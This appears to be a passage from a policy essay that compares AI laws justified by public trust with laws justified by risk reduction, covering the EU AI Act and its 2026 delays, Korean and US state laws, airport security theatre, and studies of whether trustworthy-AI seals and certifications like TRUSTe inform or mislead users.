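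Kling applied the theory to Elizabeth Warren's role in the new US consumer finance agency, and expected banks to do better with her there than without her. One of his readers objected that the banks would hardly fight her if she were only a symbol. Another wondered whether they were only pretending to fight, which would make the theory very hard to refute. The first reader has a point, since a safety duty that firms spend heavily to defeat probably costs them more than a symbol would, although it may still do little for safety.

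Edelman wrote mostly about statutes and agencies. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a related argument about inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that much of what auditing produces is comfort. Hardly anyone can observe how many failures an audit has prevented. Auditors often check an organisation's system for controlling its work rather than the work itself, so organisations learn to keep records that auditors can check. When a scandal reveals that the auditors missed something, people usually demand more auditing.

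Power's argument complicates the division between visible and hidden measures. Patients see neither the testing of diagnostic software nor an audit of the firm that makes it. But if the auditor only confirms that the firm has a written policy on testing, the software may be no safer afterwards. A trust target could direct money to such audits as well as to labels, because the public sees only the certificate.

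### The airport checkpoint

Airport screening is a difficult case for the theory that a trust target explains visible measures. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its main justification was to prevent more of them. Yet the security expert Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theatre" to describe the agency, according to Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*. Schneier (2009), in *Is Aviation Security Mostly for Show?*, defines it as measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security", such as stationing National Guard troops in American airports after the attacks with no bullets in their guns. He thinks the best defences, such as intelligence and police investigation, are largely invisible, and that politicians prefer measures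 modelled on the last attack, such as confiscating liquids.

In 2015 ABC News reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. One tester set off an alarm, and the screeners who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. John Roth, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, told Congress that his testers had found "layers of security simply missing". Two years later his office again found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures (DHS OIG, 2017), although a source told ABC News that the results had improved.

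Security work that passengers don't see has also suffered at airports. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports that the TSA failed to enforce its vetting rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them.

The checkpoints may still be useful. Unlike testers, attackers face prison if they are caught, so even poor screening may deter some of them. Experts still disagree about how much the screening adds.

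But a law can evidently aim to reduce risk and still favour what people can see. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) offers an explanation. In its model, voters can observe measures against particular tactics but not general measures that work against many. A government that wants to win the next election spends more on the observable measures than is best for society. The waste is greatest when the government cares less about counterterrorism than voters do, or when terrorists have many tactics to choose from and can switch to one that the visible measures don't cover. The wish to win the election is enough to produce this overspending, even if the law doesn't mention public confidence.

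Theatre can therefore arise without a trust aim, and a trust aim does not always produce it. A regulator who wants trust will choose hidden measures if people learn enough from incidents. Some visible measures also reduce risk. Schneier told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and "teaching passengers they need to fight back". The second works only because passengers know about it. An allergy label likewise protects only the people who read it.

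Security theatre may fail to reassure. An essay from the libertarian Cato Institute suggests that once the fear after an attack has faded, elaborate screening reminds passengers of the danger and convinces them that they would be unsafe without it. If so, a regulator that actually measured trust might abolish some of this screening. Other writers defend the reassurance itself. Langlois (2009), in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, describes an argument that it helped by getting frightened people out of their cars and back onto planes.

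The airport case suggests that what voters can see matters more than a law's stated aim. The aim still makes a difference when someone reveals that the visible measures don't work. Under a law meant to stop attacks, missing 67 of 70 test weapons is plainly a failure. According to The Washington Times (2015), the disclosure led to the removal of the TSA's acting director, and the agency later opened a training academy for screeners. If Congress had created the TSA to make passengers feel safe, TSA officials could have replied that passengers did feel safe and that the only problem was the leak.

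### Three predictions

If aiming to raise trust matters in its own right, it should have effects beyond those of ordinary electoral pressure. AI laws differ in how much they emphasise trust, so comparing them can test three predictions.

Laws that aim to raise trust are likely to devote a larger share of their duties to things users see, such as notices, labels and explanations, than laws that aim to reduce risk. The share is a better comparison than the number, because a long law has more duties of every kind. The laws being compared also have to cover similar products. A shopping chatbot may need a notice more than months of testing, so a law about such chatbots might consist mostly of notices whatever its aim.

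When money runs short or firms complain about costs, lawmakers who aim at trust will probably drop hidden duties first. Suppose the toy regulator starts with 5 units of testing and 5 of labels, people learn nothing from incidents, and she loses 4 units. If she wants trust, she cuts testing, and the harm avoided falls from 25 points to 9, whereas cutting labels to limit harm would lower it only to 21. Lobbying could also lead lawmakers to drop hidden duties first, because these often cost firms more, so the fairest test would compare hidden and visible duties that cost about the same.

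Finally, governments that aim at trust will probably be more reluctant to publish bad results. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of that aim, because there can be good security reasons for it. Roth (2015) hoped that the days of the TSA "sweeping its problems under the rug" were coming to an end, but Roth (2016) could still describe the test results to senators only as "troubling and disappointing", because the details were secret and a terrorist could have used them. It would be more telling if a regulator withheld results that are no use to attackers, such as a symptom checker's poor record on rare diseases. Publishing that record could lead patients with unusual symptoms to go to a doctor instead, which gives a regulator who wants less harm good reason to publish it, but a regulator who wants people to trust the app and keep using it has a reason to withhold it.

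## What AI laws justified by trust or by risk require

If aiming to raise trust leads lawmakers to choose visible measures, those measures should make up a larger share of laws justified by trust than of laws justified by risk. Only a few AI laws state their reasons clearly enough to compare. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, can also be used to test which duties lawmakers give up first, because in July 2026 they delayed some of its duties and not others.

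### How the EU came to aim at uptake

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 1* says the Act's main purposes are to make the EU's single market work better and to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". It also says the Act must strongly protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The aim of increasing AI uptake goes back to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options for a law. The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, wrote that lack of trust was "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", along with too little investment and too few skills. It gave no footnote for this claim. It expected a clear legal framework to build trust among consumers and businesses, and so speed up uptake. It also called building an "ecosystem of trust" a policy objective in itself.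 The Commission wanted regulation to concentrate on minimising potential harms too, especially the most significant ones, but it did not say which aim should take priority if they conflicted.

We should be careful about reading too much into Article 1's mention of the market, because the Act would have included it whatever its drafters cared about most. The EU has no general power to pass safety laws. According to the preamble in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), the EU relied on a treaty article that lets it harmonise national rules so that goods and services can cross borders. The treaty did not require the drafters to mention uptake, though.

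Article 1 also refers to the uptake of *trustworthy* AI, and *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust. A government could pursue the uptake of trustworthy AI just by making AI safer and letting people learn that it is. The White Paper is better evidence of an aim to raise trust, because the Commission wrote there that it wanted to give citizens the confidence to use AI.

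The White Paper also proposed a voluntary quality label that firms could use to advertise their lower-risk AI products as trustworthy. Few measures fit the aim of raising trust better, but the final Act has no such label and only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

### What users see and what they don't

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone software for uses such as hiring, education and border control, and AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The Act has separate requirements for chatbots and AI-generated content, and for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

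Most of the visible duties are in Article 50. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* summarises them. Firms must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions or to categorise people by biometric data must tell them. Organisations must also disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

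Article 50 also requires firms that make generative AI to add marks to its output that software can detect. Most people will never notice these marks.

The Commission wants the notices to foster trust, but also to help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". Calibrating trust is a better aim than simply raising it, although whether notices achieve this is an open question.

High-risk systems must also carry the CE mark, which already appears on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Article 48*, makers must fix it visibly and legibly, or use a digital version for systems they supply digitally. The reason lawmakers gave for the mark, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129*, is that marked systems should be able to move freely within the EU market. So although the mark looks like a pure trust measure, it may matter more to customs officers than to users.

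The other main duties for high-risk systems work out of users' sight. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Articles 9 to 15 require it to:

- look for risks throughout the software's life and reduce them (Article 9);
- use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 10);
- document how the system works (Article 11);
- make the system keep logs (Article 12);
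- tell employers what the system can and can't do (Article 13);
- design it so that a person can oversee it (Article 14);
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack (Article 15).

A rejected applicant sees none of this, although she may benefit from all of it.

Users also see little of the work required for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The public can read the training-data summaries, but few users of a chatbot are likely to look for them.

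That makes 21 duties: five in Article 50, seven in Articles 9 to 15, the CE mark and eight for general-purpose models. Ordinary users would notice five of them, or about a quarter. This count is crude because it leaves out the bans and the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, and it counts a one-line notice the same as a risk-management system that could occupy a team for a year. Measured by cost, the visible share would probably be much smaller. So a law meant to increase uptake can still consist mostly of duties that users don't see, and the claim that aiming for trust leads to little besides labels is wrong about the AI Act as lawmakers wrote it.

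### Is trustworthy the same as acceptably risky?

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces the EU AI Act's idea of trustworthiness to guidelines written by an expert group that the Commission appointed. The guidelines list seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal then narrowed this idea by treating AI as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable.

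The proposed EU AI Act banned AI whose risks were "unacceptable". Before selling a high-risk system, its maker had to reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check that it met the law's requirements. The final Act kept this structure.

Laux and colleagues object that the maker, who wants to sell the product, usually decides which risks are acceptable. Makers of many high-risk systems may do their own assessments. Where the law requires an outside assessor, the maker chooses and pays it, so an assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

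Citizens may also distinguish between uses of AI that the law treats alike. In a Japanese study that Laux and colleagues describe, people trusted government chatbots less for questions about parental support than for questions about sorting waste. The 2021 proposal put neither use in the high-risk category.

Their other objection is that a single line between acceptable and unacceptable risk can't reflect how trustworthiness depends on continuing checks and on people being able to hold someone to account. A system that deserves trust on the day it goes on sale may not deserve it two years later. Such a line may also encourage superficial ways of gaining trust. For example, a firm could appoint a human reviewer who has almost no influence on decisions, and people might trust the system more because a human was involved.

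Ho and Caals (2024) give the best reply in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*. They argue that the Act uses acceptable risk as a means to an end and does not equate it with trustworthiness. No patient can investigate every AI system in a hospital, so she needs signs of trustworthiness that she can rely on without investigating for herself. The CE mark is one such sign, and regulators oversee the process behind it. In their view, the Act creates conditions in which trust is reasonable rather than trying to engineer trust directly. They also note that Article 9 requires makers to manage risks throughout a system's life, not only before sale.

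This reply answers the objection about time fairly well, but not the one about who decides. The signs help only if they track the product's quality, and the maker still does most of the assessing. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor. Once the marks appear, an applicant whose CV goes through a CE-marked hiring tool will be relying mainly on the seller's own assessment of it.

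An official who believes that trustworthy AI is just AI with acceptable risks will promote it by reducing risks, so her belief may be reassuring when she has to choose between visible and hidden measures. The greater danger is that she will assume people's trust will follow. Laux and colleagues looked for studies of what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI and found nine that met their criteria, none of which had participants from the EU.

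### Laws from Korea and the United States

South Korea names trust in the title of its AI law, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust, usually known as the AI Basic Act. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Firms must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as health care and lending. They must also label generated content and make the label on a deepfake easy to recognise.

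The Korean law also requires safety work that the public doesn't see. Firms that offer high-impact AI must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents.

A firm that fails to give users advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) straight away, while one that neglects its risk management faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order to put things right. We would expect a law that aims at trust to penalise the more visible failure more readily, but ease of enforcement could also explain the difference. An inspector can easily see whether a notice is missing, while judging whether a firm has managed its risks well takes more work and leaves more room for honest disagreement. The government has promised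 not to impose fines for at least the first year.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that an AI model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require any notice to chatbot users.

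Governor Gavin Newsom promoted SB 53 as a law that "builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves". A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. One of his reasons was that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 also focuses on the largest models and requires less of their developers, so it seems no less likely to create false security.

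New York's RAISE Act developed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

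Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, similar to the veto in Carpenter and colleagues' approval model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a bill concerned with severe risk does not necessarily impose strict rules.

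| Law | Main reason | What users see | What they don't see | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uptake of trustworthy AI, and protection from harm | Chatbot notices, deepfake labels, CE marks | Risk management, data checks, model evaluations | Notices and general-purpose model duties apply; high-risk duties delayed |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Development of AI, and trust in it | Advance notices, content labels | Risk management, human oversight | In force; fines on hold |
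| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Almost nothing | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Severe harm | Almost nothing | Similar to California's | Applies from January 2027 |

The table seems to confirm the prediction that trust laws have a larger share of visible duties, but the comparison is imperfect because the laws cover different products. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers of the most capable models, while the EU and Korean laws also cover chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes.

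Most of the difference disappears when we compare rules for the same product. The EU's duties for developers of the most capable models closely resemble California's, and ordinary users would notice neither. California has a separate law for chatbots, SB 243, passed after reports that chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The reason for that law was risk, yet it requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to remind users known to be minors every three hours. It also requires a protocol for dealing with talk of suicide. The kind of product seems to explain the choice of measures better than the stated aim does.

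The American laws also suggest that trust laws aren't the only ones to lose their hidden duties. The original bills were about severe harm, but the final laws left out their shutdown controls, outside audits and ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Many AI companies had lobbied against them. The remaining requirements were mostly paperwork, some of it public. Power's argument about auditing applies here too, since a published plan is easier to check than the safety of the model it describes.

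An argument from trust can also lead to measures the public does not see. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI to civil aviation in September. Thousands of standards govern how firms build and service aircraft and how authorities manage airspace. She said that without such assurances, neither passengers nor crew would board, and the industry would never have grown. She wanted better ways to test AI systems and more technical capacity to evaluate advanced models.

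Passengers see very little of the work she described, but aviation is a favourable case because everyone hears about a plane crash. An airline regulator who wanted only to raise confidence would still have to prevent crashes. In the toy regulator's terms, aviation has a high L, meaning that people learn a lot from harm, so the same measures serve both aims. A biased hiring tool has no equivalent of a crash, so the aviation argument is much weaker there.

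### What the EU delayed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It entered into force in late July, days before many of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin.

| Duty | Mostly visible to users? | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices about chatbots and deepfakes | Yes | August 2026 | No change |
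| Machine-readable marks on AI content | No | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | No | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products | No | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No | August 2025 | No change |
| Ban on AI sexual images made without consent, and on AI child abuse material | No | None | 2 December 2026 |

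The notices required by the EU AI Act began on time, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms, but lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties by 12 or 16 months. At first sight, this is what critics of making trust the aim would predict, since firms complained about costs and lawmakers kept on schedule the duties whose results people can see.

For example, a symptom-checker chatbot must now make clear that it is AI. If it also counts as a high-risk medical device, the AI Act's requirements on its accuracy and training data will not apply until August 2028. Patients will therefore notice the disclosure two years before the rules that could improve the app's answers take effect. In the meantime, EU law on medical devices already requires evidence that such products work.

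A maker that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date has to meet the requirements only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Postponing the duties for hiring software by 16 months therefore also exempts hiring software that firms launch in those months, unless they make such a change.

The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust but leaves the details to standards bodies, and firms can't easily prepare to meet standards that haven't been written. In the preamble to the Omnibus, lawmakers add that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, also attributes the delay partly to problems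 with standards. Chatbot notices hardly need a technical standard. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) came out only on 20 July, less than two weeks before the notices were due, but lawmakers let the notice requirement go ahead anyway.

This explanation is largely convincing but incomplete. The Commission had first proposed to start the high-risk duties soon after it confirmed that standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead, so firms will have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early that year. Fixed dates make planning easier, and competitiveness was clearly part of the motive. In the Council's announcement, Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which then held the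 presidency, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

The delay also covered some visible duties. The AI Act requires employers to tell job applicants when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. This notice costs employers little and needs no technical standard, yet lawmakers postponed it to December 2027 with the rest of the high-risk rules. In effect they postponed the CE mark too, because only high-risk systems carry it. Lawmakers could easily have kept the notice on its original schedule if they had cared above all about what people can see, or if they had worried only about late standards. They seem to have postponed the high-risk rules together because that was simpler than reviewing each duty.

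Meanwhile, lawmakers delayed some hidden duties only partly or not at all. They kept the date for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to fine those models' developers on the same day that the notice duties took effect. Machine-readable marking, the one hidden duty in Article 50, got a grace period, but only for systems already on the market, whose makers had to alter working software. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, Parliament and the Council made this period shorter than the Commission had proposed.

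The new ban also depends on hidden safeguards. A firm whose image generator could foreseeably produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent must take reasonable steps to prevent this, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. This fits the idea that lawmakers turn to hidden safeguards when people notice the harm, because victims of fake nude pictures often know what has happened to them, which people harmed by a biased hiring tool usually don't.

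The Omnibus is weak evidence for the critics, because late standards alone could produce most of this pattern of delays. Suppose the pattern had a 90% chance of occurring if the trust aim influenced lawmakers, and a 75% chance if it did not. (Both numbers are guesses.) Someone who initially thought such an influence was 50% likely should then think it is about 55% likely.

The comparison between countries is not much stronger. Korea and the EU both have a larger share of visible duties than California and New York. But if the stated aim made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, the two trust laws would take the top two places one time in six. New York took much of its final text from California, so there are arguably only three independent laws, which raises the chance of a coincidence to one in three. Even a perfect ranking could not separate the effect of the stated aim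 from the effects of the choice of products or each country's legal traditions.

Comparing many rules for the same kind of product would be more informative, as would following bills from first draft to final text and recording which duties lawmakers dropped. The AI Act may also provide a better test in 2027. If the standards are ready by then and lawmakers still postpone the high-risk duties again while keeping the notices, unfinished standards will not explain the delay.

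## What seals and certificates do to trust

The final AI Act left out the voluntary quality label that the Commission's White Paper had proposed, but private organisations now award their own labels. Know Center (2026), an Austrian research centre, offers a "Trustworthy AI" seal for AI tools and models and describes trust as a key competitive factor. Firms presumably want such seals to win customers. Whether a seal should win customers depends on which products get it.

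### When a seal is evidence

Suppose there are 1,000 symptom checkers on the market, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. Someone who knows nothing else about an app should think it 80% likely to be good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability she should arrive at after seeing a seal:

P(good | seal) = P(seal | good) × P(good) / [P(seal | good) × P(good) + P(seal | bad) × P(bad)]

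P(good | seal) is the probability that an app with the seal is good, and P(seal | good) is the share of good apps that have the seal. The table applies the formula to three invented seals.

| | Good apps with the seal | Bad apps with the seal | Chance that an app with the seal is good | Chance that an app without it is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict seal | 480 of 800 (60%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 96% | 64% |
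| Random seal | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80% | 80% |
| Perverse seal | 240 of 800 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 67% | 88% |

A seal should raise a user's confidence in an app only if good apps get it more often than bad ones do. The economist Benjamin Edelman derived this condition in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) to test the seals on websites.

How much her confidence should rise depends on how much more often good apps get the seal than bad ones. Good apps get the strict seal six times as often, so seeing it raises the odds that an app is good from 4 to 1 to 24 to 1, a 96% chance. If only 6% of good apps and 1% of bad ones had a seal, it would be just as convincing on the few apps that had it.

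An informative seal should also lower trust in the apps that lack it. Under the strict seal, people should have 96% confidence in the 500 apps that carry it and 64% in the other 500. The average is still 80% because the seal has not changed how many apps are good. The seal is useful because it helps people tell good apps from bad ones. But to justifiably raise overall trust in AI, a government needs a seal that improves the products, perhaps because makers repair their apps to qualify for it.

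### Whether AI seals persuade people

Several experiments have found that a seal makes people trust AI more. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) used a real Swiss label with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. They asked 302 Swiss adults to pick one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing disease or screening job applicants. Participants rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated each again as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by about 8 points for the high-stakes uses and 5 for the low-stakes ones.

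The study may overstate these gains, because it had no control group that rated the AI twice without seeing a label. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Participants who said yes would have looked inconsistent if they then gave the same rating as before.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw a label. They ran three experiments with invented AI systems, such as one that decides which job applicants to interview, and measured trust and intention to use on seven-point scales. In the first, with 128 people, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and intention to use it by 1.10. The effects were much larger in the second, with 232 people. A plain label raised trust in competence by 2.06 points,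 and one that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63.

The third experiment is the best guide to the size of the effect because its 846 participants were chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers had recruited people for the earlier two through social media and direct messages. Trust in competence averaged 5.06 with the label and 4.27 without it, a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Intention to use averaged 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it. The label had about the same effect for music recommendations as for job applications.

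Part of the gap may arise because the missing label lowered trust. Participants in the group without the label read that some AI systems had earned one and that this system had not, which on the Bayesian account is a reason to trust it less.

Everyone in the third experiment also rated a second system that had no label. People who had seen a label on the first system rated the unlabeled one's competence 0.30 points lower than people who had not, and were less inclined to use it. This may be sensible, since they had also read that a panel of experts checks systems before awarding the label, which makes a missing label more informative. Or the second system may have looked worse beside a certified one. Either way, a firm that can't afford certification could lose customers when its competitors get certified, even if its product is just as good.

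### When seals fail to persuade

Two preregistered studies found little or no effect on trust. One of them, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but raised it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, because someone who thinks the issuer is careless or corrupt will assume that bad products get the seal as easily as good ones.

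In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest as much of it as they liked. Some had a human adviser, and the rest had an AI called FinBot. One FinBot group learned nothing about its quality. Another read that TÜV, an inspection company that Germans know from car safety checks, had certified it. A third read that a mathematical proof had shown that it worked correctly.

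Average trust in FinBot was 3.16 out of 5 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. People entrusted it with about €52,000, €54,000 and €56,000 respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. The proof did make people feel they understood FinBot better. Trust changed substantially once participants learned whether their imaginary investment had gained or lost money over five years.

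Distrust of the issuer is unlikely to explain this result, given TÜV's reputation. The wording may matter more. The certificate's description included a warning that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", because TÜV had checked standards and processes. De Almeida and colleagues told participants, without such a warning, that experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. If the warning made the difference, a seal persuades people less when its issuer is candid about its limits, so an issuer who wants trust has a reason to omit them. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

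Tausch and colleagues also consider whether a seal helps only when trust starts out low. The Swiss results fit this idea, since trust rose more for the high-stakes uses, which people had initially trusted less. The British results don't, because the label's effect hardly depended on the stakes.

The scope of a certificate may also matter. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) tested different designs on 203 Germans and found that, for low-risk AI, certificates covering a firm's whole system for managing AI seemed to work best. Such certificates are open to Michael Power's complaint that auditing often checks an organisation's procedures instead of its work.

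### Persuasion without calibration

None of these experiments varied how good the AI was, since the systems were imaginary. They measured how persuasive seals are, but not whether seals bring people's trust closer to what a system can do.

Trustworthiness labels can change how much people trust a product even when the labels carry no information about it. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a randomly assigned red, yellow or green light for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Trust followed the colours closely, while advertising slogans had no effect. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly responded more strongly to the colours, so self-rated knowledge may offer little protection against a misleading label.

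The participants had good reason to believe the labels, since they had read that the colours reflected seven European criteria for trustworthy AI. But they rated products with no label about as highly as products with a yellow light. That would be too generous in a real market with voluntary labels, because makers whose products would get a red light can decline the label, so unlabelled products are likely to be worse than average.

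A 2026 experiment varied the reliability of an AI that 644 people used to identify bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of the research, reports that before using the AI, participants trusted it more if it was certified than if it was not (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, their trust depended mainly on its reliability, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust in it.

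The certificate also led people to follow an unreliable system's correct advice more often. This is an improvement only if they did not also follow more of its wrong advice, because a seal that made people accept all advice would have the same effect.

The certificate's effect fades, which is reassuring for products whose mistakes people notice. A driver soon finds out that a navigation app is bad. But a patient who follows a symptom checker's wrong advice may recover anyway and never learn that the advice was wrong. A misleading seal is therefore likely to keep trust miscalibrated longest where users get the least feedback.

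*Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) simulated a market for AI systems and varied how many were low quality. Participants made better decisions overall when they had even partial information about quality. A better test of seals could use a similar design, giving seals to good systems more often than to bad ones and then counting how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

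### Who gets the seal

Outside the laboratory, a product carries a seal only if its maker applied for one. In the late 1990s, American companies threatened with privacy regulation set up TRUSTe, which awarded seals to websites that met its privacy standards. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed such private seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules. Large firms such as Microsoft and eBay displayed TRUSTe's seal.

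Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million popular websites, using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
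| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 0.17% of trustworthy ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's confidence in a site, but only from 97.5% to 94.6%, because most sites with the seal were still trustworthy.

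Seals can attract the least trustworthy sites, a pattern economists call adverse selection. The classic example is insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to make a claim. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown, shady site may gain a great deal. A careful certifier will reject the shady site, but if the certifier mostly accepts what applicants say about themselves, as TRUSTe tended to, the site can buy the seal as easily as any other.

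TRUSTe earned fees of up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and nothing from those it rejected. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a member to change anything. Its terms and conditions forbade users to rely on its certifications.

People can go on believing such a seal, and firms can go on paying for it, because reputations take time to fade. TRUSTe's first members were mostly respectable companies, and visitors who learned to trust the seal on their sites went on trusting it elsewhere. The share of members rated untrustworthy in SiteAdvisor's data rose from none of the 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures cover all members, while the 5.4% covers only popular sites. Benjamin Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the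 trend is less certain than the comparison in the table.

Another possible explanation is that TRUSTe's members had more complicated websites, with more features that could fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, members were still less trustworthy than other sites, though the difference was smaller.

### TRUSTe's reply and a stricter rival

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This is fair, because TRUSTe's website seal did not restrict how much email a site sent or what its software did, so a site could obey TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors who saw the seal probably cared about spam and spyware too. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

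TRUSTe added that 12% of applicants failed to get its seal, and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. The criticism could still be right even if both claims are true. Suppose 10% of good sites and 30% of bad ones apply for a seal, and the certifier accepts 90% of the good applicants and 60% of the bad ones. The screening helps, but 9% of good sites and 18% of bad ones end up with the seal, so the seal is still a bad sign. Screening has to be strict enough to outweigh the higher rate at which bad sites apply, and TRUSTe said that it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

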